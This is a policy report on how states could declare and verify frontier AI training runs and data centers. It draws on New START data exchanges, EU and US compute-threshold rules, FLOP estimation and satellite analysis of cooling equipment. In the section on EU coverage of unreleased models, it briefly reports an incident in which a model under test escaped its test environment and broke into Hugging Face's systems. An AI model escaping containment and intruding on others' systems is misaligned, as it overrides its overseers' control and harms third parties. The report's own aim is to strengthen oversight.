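New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range weapons and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US administration wrote for the Senate, explains how the two countries kept track of each other's weapons. Within 45 days, each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and each updated the whole list every six months. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a number that its owner applied and could not change. If inspectors found a weapon whose number was not on the list, they knew it was undeclared.

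Notifications kept the list current between updates. When a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to report the change. The owner filled in a form, published by the US Defense Department, with the type of missile, the silo's name and coordinates, the missile's identifier, and the new total. Each side also gave at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite.

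The negotiators settled details that an AI declaration would also need to settle. In the database, three dashes meant that a country had no such item, and three asterisks meant that it had one and would send the data later, so neither case was left as an ambiguous blank. The negotiators also agreed on how to count warheads. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, and a missile counted as the number of reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on the way down) mounted on it. Under the previous treaty, signed in Moscow in 2002, each country had used its own method. Countries exchanging chip totals would need a shared conversion rule, even a crude one, to avoid the same problem.

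Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's operating bases up to ten times a year. The host told inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on every missile at the base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. If one missile in ten carried more than declared, a single random choice would have a 10% chance of finding one, and ten such choices would have about a 65% chance. Up to eight further inspections a year covered other sites and weapons that were not deployed. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

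Hardly any of this reached the public. Each government could publish its own data, but it needed the other's agreement to release the other's data beyond a few overall totals. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website that tracks the Russian arsenal, notes that analysts could normally obtain the unclassified American data on request, but never the detailed Russian data. Confidentiality probably made exact figures acceptable to Moscow. Two governments exchanging AI declarations could also agree to keep exact figures confidential, though this would limit public scrutiny.

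### Suspension, expiry and what is left

The exchange had run for twelve years under a binding treaty, but it ended in stages, and the flow of information stopped within about three months in 2023. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused an American attempt to restart them in August 2022. On 28 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data update in March and its treaty notifications from 1 June, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It published its overall totals in May 2023, but Russia provided none for comparison.

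Satellites made up for part of the loss. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but does not rule out that it exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. A satellite can show a new silo or submarine, but inspectors have to look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. Similarly, governments watching a rival's AI program could probably see a large data center being built without knowing what its chips were computing.

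Two older, simpler agreements outlasted the suspension of New START. Russia said it would keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The United States also continued those notices, as well as notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. Both countries have an interest in not mistaking a test for an attack, and neither agreement depends on New START. This is a reason to put an AI incident channel and an AI declaration in separate documents, so that a dispute over one need not end the other.

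New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its limits informally for a year, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. His statement did not restore the exchange of data, so Russia's conditional promise about numbers has no declarations to support it. The State Department's annual reports have also ended, and NTI points out that the public has therefore lost a regular account of how the United States saw Russia's compliance.

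No new treaty has replaced it. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control had resumed, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). There were still no negotiations in any format when the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) went to press for December. A data exchange by itself might be easier to agree on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) mentions experts who favor such exchanges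 to reduce risk when there is no treaty.

### Notice before a launch

The Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notices to a much larger group of states. It is a political commitment that states began joining in November 2002, and it now has more than 140 members, including the United States, Russia and India. China has not joined. Once a year, members outline their policies on ballistic missiles and space rockets and report how many of each class they launched in the previous year. Before each launch, they send the other members a notice giving the vehicle's general class, the planned launch period, the launch area and the direction of flight. Austria's foreign ministry handles the messages.

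The code's members report very little and accept no inspections, which helps explain why so many states joined. Most have no long-range missiles, so they only have to file one nearly empty form a year. Despite the large membership, the notices that matter come from the few members that conduct launches. An AI pledge could similarly attract dozens of states that train no frontier models without including any of the two or three that do.

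The launch notice adapts well to AI. A government could announce a large training run by its size class, approximate start date and the data center's region without revealing the model's design. Other governments would find this harder to check than a missile notice. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile's bright exhaust within moments, so the United States and Russia can compare each notice with a launch and spot any launch that wasn't announced. A training run may increase a data center's electricity use, but so may a rise in the company's customers.

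### Warhead totals, published and withdrawn

A government can publish figures on its own, without an agreement with another state. On 3 May 2010 the Obama administration announced the current size of the American nuclear stockpile, which had been secret for decades. Britain followed within the month, saying it would have no more than 225 warheads. Nobody had negotiated this exchange, but the two countries are close allies, and Russia and China did not join in.

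These are some of the American figures since then:

| Announced | Date of the figure | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | September 2009 | 5,113 |
| January 2017 | September 2016 | 4,018 |
| March 2018 | September 2017 | 3,822 |
| October 2021 | September 2020 | 3,750 |
| July 2024 | September 2023 | 3,748 |

The Trump administration released the US nuclear stockpile figure for 2017 but in 2019 refused to release the next one. The Biden administration filled in the missing years in October 2021, then published nothing more until July 2024. According to a United Nations (2025) working paper, that release also covered changes in the stockpile since 1945 and the number of weapons dismantled since 1994. Because the releases had no fixed date, a missing one was much less noticeable than China's missing plutonium forms.

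Nobody outside the American government can check these totals. They also leave out retired warheads that are intact but awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia together have roughly 2,700 of these. A government that declared only the AI chips "in service" could likewise omit a warehouse of working chips without stating anything false.

In 2010 Britain promised to have no more than 120 operational warheads and to cut its total stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s. In March 2021, in a review of defense and foreign policy, the government instead raised the stockpile ceiling to 260 and said it would stop giving figures for operational warheads, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. It made these changes in a few sentences, with no notice period and no need for another state's agreement. The ceiling is still public, but it doesn't show whether any increase is slight or large.

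Britain and China both disclosed less about their nuclear programs when those programs were changing direction. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the incentive is clear, since a government has most to hide when its numbers are changing. AI declarations would be especially vulnerable to this secrecy because their numbers would change constantly. The 2020 figure for American warheads was off by only two in 2023, but a three-year-old figure for a country's AI chips would be nearly worthless.

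A state could make any retreat from reporting slower and more visible by writing the reporting date into law or promising six months' notice before stopping. The wording would need care. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, but Russia announced a "suspension" instead, which the treaty did not provide for, and stopped sending data the same day.

### Weighing plutonium and counting software

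Nuclear declarations can be checked against a physical substance, an advantage that no drafting can give to AI declarations. Plutonium gives off radiation that instruments can measure through a sealed container, and its mix of isotopes shows roughly how long it spent in a reactor. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place at a time, so an inspector can add production to last year's stock, subtract what the owner used, and compare the result with what is in storage.

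Even this accounting has limits. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%, they may be unable to account for as much as 80 kilograms a year, or ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

An AI model is a file, so inspectors cannot account for it by weight as they do nuclear material. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a balance of stocks cannot show that there is an undeclared copy. Nor can a government prove that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors also cannot determine the size of the training run from the file. They could count the model's parameters, but the total FLOP also depends on how much data the developer used in training, which is recorded only in the developer's records.

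The parts of an AI declaration that inspectors can check are therefore likely to be those about the chips, the buildings and the electricity supply. Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, much as they read the identifiers on missiles. They would still learn less than they do from inspecting plutonium, because a rack of chips can serve ordinary customers in the morning and train an undeclared model in the afternoon, whereas plutonium in a sealed container stays there until someone breaks the seal.

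## Registering large training runs

The pledge covers training runs, so the declaration needs a register of them, even though chips and buildings are easier to inspect. Laws in Europe and the United States require AI companies to report some of the same information to regulators, and lawmakers have already faced most of the definition problems that drafters of a register would face.

### What an entry would contain

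The hypothetical entry below covers one training run. The government would file the middle column before the run starts and the last column after it ends.

| Field | Notice before the run | Report after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2027-04 | 2027-04 |
| Responsible body | Ministry of Science; contractor Alder Computing | No change |
| Site | Harrow Flats data center, building 2 | No change |
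| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2027 | 1 March to 29 May 2027 |
| Size | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hardware | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit numbers, 35% utilization expected | Same chips, 33% utilization |
| Purpose | General-purpose model for public research institutes | No change |
| Lineage | New model; run 2026-11's model wrote part of the training data | No change |
| Safety testing | Tests for cyberattack and bioweapon skills planned for April and June | National AI institute finished testing on 18 June |

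The responsible body is whoever ordered the run, along with any contractor that carried it out. If the entry named only the contractor, a ministry's program could pass for a private one. The EU's AI Act deals with this by defining a model's "provider" to include an organization or public authority that has someone else develop the model.

Lineage means the earlier models that a new one builds on, whether the developer trained one of them further, merged several, or used their output as training data. Product names don't reliably show lineage. The European Commission treats all versions that a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, even if the company markets them as new. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data.) The Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished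 technical details to tell whether a release is really new. Numbering training runs would make lineage easier to trace, much as New START's identifiers made missiles easier to track.

The purpose field is the hardest to check, because a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything. In the safety-testing field, a state can leave out the results, which might show a rival what the model can do. It should still give the test dates and the tester's name, since other governments could then ask the tester whether it did the work.

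A register does not need to include training code or data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give inspectors supervised access to both before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would need this access because the treaty would ban most large runs and allow the rest to use only approved techniques. A state that promises only to be open about its runs can keep its methods private.

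### Calculating the size of a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate a run's total FLOP. A developer can calculate it from the model's design:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the chunks of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's output, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments, for a total of about six. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

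The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion parameters in the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues use. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

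The other method starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

The invented entry lists 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 35% utilization, they perform about 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second together, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. They pass 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days and reach about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

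The peak speed in this example is for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, an H100's peak speed is half that, 989 × 10^12 operations per second. A reader who assumed the 16-bit speed would get 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the same chips and dates, so the entry has to state the number format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

When both methods are available, their estimates should roughly match. A dense model with a trillion parameters, trained on 90 trillion tokens, also needs 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that declared this run but described a model a tenth of that size would have to explain what the remaining compute was used for.

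The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for a company that only has to say whether it will pass a threshold, but it is too loose for a register. On a run of 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 30% is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide a separate run above 10^26 FLOP. The notice could be approximate, but the final report should come from the operator's logs and have a much smaller margin of error.

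### Before, during or after the run

Notice before a run is most useful to other governments, because they can ask questions while the answers still matter. It is also feasible, since developers have to reserve chips months ahead. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before they begin the large pretraining run. But a run may stop early after a technical failure, or go on for an extra month because the model is still improving.

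If a government must give notice once a run crosses the threshold, there is less to dispute because the crossing has already happened. But the notice comes late. The run in the example crosses 10^26 FLOP on day 17, and a government with two weeks to report it could wait until day 31, when a third of the run is over. On a faster cluster, the run might be finished by then.

A report made after a training run ends can give exact figures, and only this report can include the final safety tests. But if it were the only report required, a state could build a frontier model in secret and announce it afterwards, which the pledge is supposed to prevent.

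The government could give notice before any run that it expects to pass the threshold, and amend the notice if the planned size changes by more than a set percentage. If a smaller run unexpectedly grows past the threshold, the government would report it within days. It would file final figures within, say, 30 days of the end of each run. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's forecasts, amendments and annual reports, compressed into a few months. Other states could object to a run but not veto it, as with notices of missile launches.

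Governments may still worry that a veto will follow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed roughly this progression for domestic rules, with companies first notifying their government of large runs, later submitting risk assessments and eventually needing approval. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty goes further and would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A state that wants only to exchange information should say in its declaration that a notice is not a request for permission.

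### What companies already have to report

Most existing rules cover companies' models, and they differ in what prompts a report.

| Rule | Models covered | Report and deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
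| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Planned and current training, security measures, safety-test results | US Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, counted cumulatively | Public report at release; serious safety incidents within 15 days | The public; state Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
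| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | State regulators | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US framework of June 2026 | The most advanced models | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | US government | Voluntary |

Of these, only the EU law and the revoked American order require notice of training itself. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the provision, requires a company to give notice within two weeks of when its model meets the requirement or the company learns that it will. According to the Commission's guidelines, the notice should include the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of the estimate. The guidelines do not mention the run's site, dates or chip type. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can request technical documentation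 covering the training process, computing resources and energy use, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The 2023 US executive order came closer to a register, because companies had to report what they planned to train. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports covering the next six months, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Belfield, writing the same month, described the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as larger than any run so far, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

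The newer American rules mostly apply when a model is released or something goes wrong with it. In California, a company can train a model for months before it must publish a report, although the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the legal status of unreleased models, notes that Illinois's AI safety law names development as a trigger but that the main disclosure duties in state laws still depend on deployment.

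The federal framework of June 2026 also applies to the release of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access to top models, under an order that disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer has usually finished the pretraining run by thirty days before release, so early access cannot replace notice of training.

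Even the EU law could miss a secret program. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu argues that this makes it unclear whether the law's duties apply to unreleased models, however dangerous they are. It cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

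The Commission has narrowed the gap through its interpretation of the law. It expects notice before training ends if the company plans to sell the model, and it treats internal use as marketing if the model is essential to a service for outside customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A ministry that used its own model to decide welfare claims might therefore be covered, but one that kept its model in a laboratory probably would not be, even without the law's exemptions for defense. Inclusion in a state's register should depend on training alone, regardless of how the government intends to use the model.

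### Who outside the government sees the reports

When a state makes a pledge to other countries, who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Outsiders know little about the American framework of 2026, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. California requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but it keeps incident reports confidential.

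The EU's system is the closest thing to an international register. American and Chinese companies that sell advanced models in Europe must notify the Commission, which acts for 27 countries, so a body outside the US and China should learn the approximate size of their largest commercial training runs. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, the legal category for those above the threshold. The law sets no date for the list and lets the Commission protect trade secrets. A foreign government reading the list might learn that a model exists, but not necessarily how large the training run was or where it took place.

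Getting the information has taken effort. The duty to notify began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. An official complained that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It put extra questions to companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

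The public summaries of training data, which the law also requires, show that a disclosure can meet a formal duty and still give readers little information. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an analysis by an Irish research group, found that many of the 39 summaries were hard to locate and that it was often unclear which models they covered. Google, for example, used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. The group could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. A government register should have one public address and one numbered entry per run, so that readers can tell what is missing.

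### How developers can stay under a threshold

Whether training crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on which computations count as one run. A developer can fall below the threshold without meaning to, and a government that wanted to hide a program could do so deliberately.

After pretraining, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. If the register counted each stage separately, a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would never appear, although its total is 1.5 × 10^26. The EU and California therefore add the stages together.

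The simple formula also undercounts the compute used when a developer trains on a selection of model-written answers. Suppose a model writes ten answers for every one used in training. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Each token the model learns from therefore takes about 26 operations per parameter, 20 for writing and six for training, which is more than four times what the formula gives. The Commission's guidelines require companies to count the compute used to generate discarded material as well, unless the data is publicly accessible.

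Cumulative counting is harder when someone else trained the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organization that modifies another's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A ministry could take a foreign model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and use another 2.5 × 10^25 to train it further without reaching that threshold. Scher and colleagues set the limit for further training of existing models at a tenth of their limit for new ones. A register could also set a lower threshold for further training, which would settle whether an agency that retrains a commercial model has to declare it.

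A developer can distill a large model by training a small one on its output, which transfers much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission counts the computation used to generate non-public output, but not the computation used to train the large model. This avoids counting the large run again for every small model that learns from it, but it also means that a state could distill a foreign company's best model and have no large run to declare. A bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The lineage field in a register would help reveal distillation, but only if distilled models had to be entered.

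A developer might avoid registering a large run by training several models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and merging them. The Commission's rules cover this case because they add up the compute used for all the merged models. They exclude experiments that only teach the researchers something, such as a trial that leads to a more efficient method. This exclusion is sensible for classifying a single product, but it leaves a large gap in a state's declaration, because a secret program could use most of its computing power on experiments and declare nothing until it was ready for the final run.

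A developer could spread the 100,000 chips in the example over 20 data centers with 5,000 each. In 90 days, each site would perform only about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the techniques to improve and warn that states may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. The register therefore has to add up the compute used for each model and list every site that contributed.

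If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. In 2025 several models near the frontier were already far below the legal thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so neither would have reached even the EU's threshold.

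### Revising the threshold and looking beyond it

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also cover a lot of routine work, since the cluster in the example passes 10^25 FLOP in 40 hours. One compromise would require a full entry for runs above 10^26 FLOP and, for runs between 10^25 and 10^26, a single line in a quarterly list giving the site, month and approximate size.

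Whatever thresholds are chosen, someone must be able to change them quickly. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A state acting alone could promise a review every six months. It should also promise to give notice before raising the threshold, since otherwise it could avoid declaring a run by setting the threshold just above it.

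A capability trigger would cover models that are dangerous despite their modest size. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a panel of scientists can alert it to candidates. The Commission's research arm also published studies in October 2025 on using safety benchmarks and a model's reach as criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But developers discover many abilities only after training, so this trigger comes too late for advance notice. It also depends on testing the model, which nobody outside a secret program could do. It works better as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement.

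The most thorough fix is to report total compute use as well as individual runs. Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at the same utilization, and the declared run would use a quarter of that. The government would have to assign the rest to categories such as smaller training runs, experiments, work for customers and idle time. A program of many small runs would then show up in the totals even if no single run reached the threshold, provided the records were honest.

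The categories would be hard to police, however. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating text, just as they do when a model answers customers, so an operator could declare weeks of training as serving customers. Other states would need a way to check the declared runs against the hardware, so they would first have to know where the data centers are.

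## Declaring data-center sites

Each entry in the register of training runs names a data center. Other states can do little with the name unless they also know how large the site is, who runs it and who else uses it. The invented entry below describes Harrow Flats, the data center in the register's example.

| Field | Invented entry | Where outsiders might already find it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a plan of three buildings | Satellite images, local permits |
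| Owner | Flats Property (buildings); Alder Computing (chips in building 2) | Permits, company statements |
| Operator | Northway Hosting | Permits, company statements |
| Tenants | Building 1: 20 companies, none using over 5 MW; building 2: Alder Computing, for the Ministry of Science | Rarely public |
| IT power | Building 1: 60 MW; building 2: 140 MW | Estimates from cooling equipment |
| Total power | 260 MW | Permits, substations |
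| Chip types | Building 1: mixed; building 2: Nvidia H100 | Guesses from the owner's purchases |
| Construction stage | Buildings 1 and 2 operating; building 3 due in March 2028 | Satellite images |
| Government use | Building 2: training models for public research institutes | Rarely public |

A data center's owner, operator and tenants are often different organizations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out what European data centers must report about their energy use, distinguishes "colocation" sites, where customers install their own servers in rented space, from "co-hosting" sites, where customers use the operator's servers. A colocation operator may know how much electricity a customer uses but not what the customer's chips are computing, so the government would have to question tenants as well as operators. It would also have to name the client behind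 any contractor, as in the register of training runs.

IT power limits how many chips a building can run. The EU regulation distinguishes two measures of it: the power demand of the installed equipment and the largest load that the building's wiring and cooling can support. A declaration should give the largest load, because an operator could fill a half-empty building with chips before the next declaration.

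A site could also be missing from one annual declaration and running at full power by the next. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the time to build 100 MW in China at 12 months. To prevent this gap, the government could add a site to its declaration when builders start clearing the land and report each building as it opens.

### Minimum size and linked buildings

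The 100-day training run in the earlier example needs nearly 40 MW of IT power. A reporting threshold at that level would be too high, because a developer can take longer or use more sites. A 10 MW site could hold about 7,000 H100s and finish the same run in 13 months. If a developer spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites, each would need only about 7 MW, so a 10 MW threshold would miss all 20 sites and a 5 MW threshold would catch them. The EU's energy rules start much lower, at 500 kW, which is enough for about 350 H100s. Those chips would need more than 20 years to finish the run.

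A threshold in megawatts has to fall as chips become more efficient. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI data centers, estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 5 MW supports about 5,900 H100-equivalents. At Huawei's less efficient Horinger site in China, 5 MW supports about 2,400.

A 5 MW threshold would also cover many data centers that only handle email or bank records. The declaration could exclude these by limiting itself to buildings that contain AI chips or have enough cooling for them. The cooling test is practical because AI servers give off far more heat in the same space than ordinary ones.

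Drafters would also need a rule for neighboring buildings. Epoch AI treats them as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. Under the EU regulation, a group of structures can be one data center, but when several data centers share a campus, each operator reports separately. A ministry could get around both rules by renting 4 MW from each of five unrelated operators on the same campus. To catch this, the declaration could also include each tenant's total power use within 10 km. It should still list buildings individually, since they open at different times and may have different users.

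### From cooling fans to megawatts

Large data centers are hard to hide even if nobody declares them. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers look for this equipment together with backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories. They usually start from a company announcement, a news report or another database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

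The researchers then count the cooling units. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies, and dividing by the cooling overhead corrects for this. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

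The first step worked very well on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute, that flow can carry away 211.7 MW of heat, less than 1% above the estimate. The permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. The building's IT power is somewhat lower, and the estimate of it depends on the overhead that Epoch AI assumes.

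Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. However, the researchers had adjusted the model to fit these data, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which for a 100 MW building means between about 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and at first got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

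Outside estimates improve with more sources. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The 51 MW spread is about enough to run and cool the 29,000 chips in the earlier example. A government could probably understate a building's power by that much without clearly contradicting the outside evidence.

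According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to learn the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. Omaha and Abilene are reasonably good evidence that power consumption can be estimated this way. Heim and Pilz are still largely right about chips, since Epoch AI usually has to infer the type from what the owner was buying when the building opened.

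### What the database misses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world total, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales.

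Most of the missing half is probably unexamined rather than hidden. The researchers mostly work from the largest sites down, and those are also the most likely to appear in the news. Data centers under 100 MW attract less attention, but together the many small sites could hold a lot of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers, without the distinctive look of a large campus. Some large data centers are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

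Information about tenants is missing because AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret, and a new customer doesn't change how the building looks from above.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In the United States, Epoch AI can often check its images against local permits. It has fewer such documents for China, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) still describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in detail. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably contain no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, and the model's estimate of their combined IT power capacity is 286 MW.

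The images also indicated which buildings were running. One building had what looked like water vapor above its cooling towers. On three of the four, some fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite's camera is recording one color after another. The fourth building showed no signs of operation, but a local government announcement in September 2026 mentioned that it had passed a completion step. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the campus, therefore gives December as the building's expected opening month.

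The entry puts the IT power in use at 170 MW. This is well below 286 MW because one building has not opened and because Epoch AI assumes, based on a reported figure for the area, that only about 76% of the racks are occupied. Cottier and Bye estimate the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison.

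It is much less clear who uses the campus. Cottier and Bye think it probably serves a variety of users, and Huawei's documents indicate that its servers are designed mainly for training and running large models.

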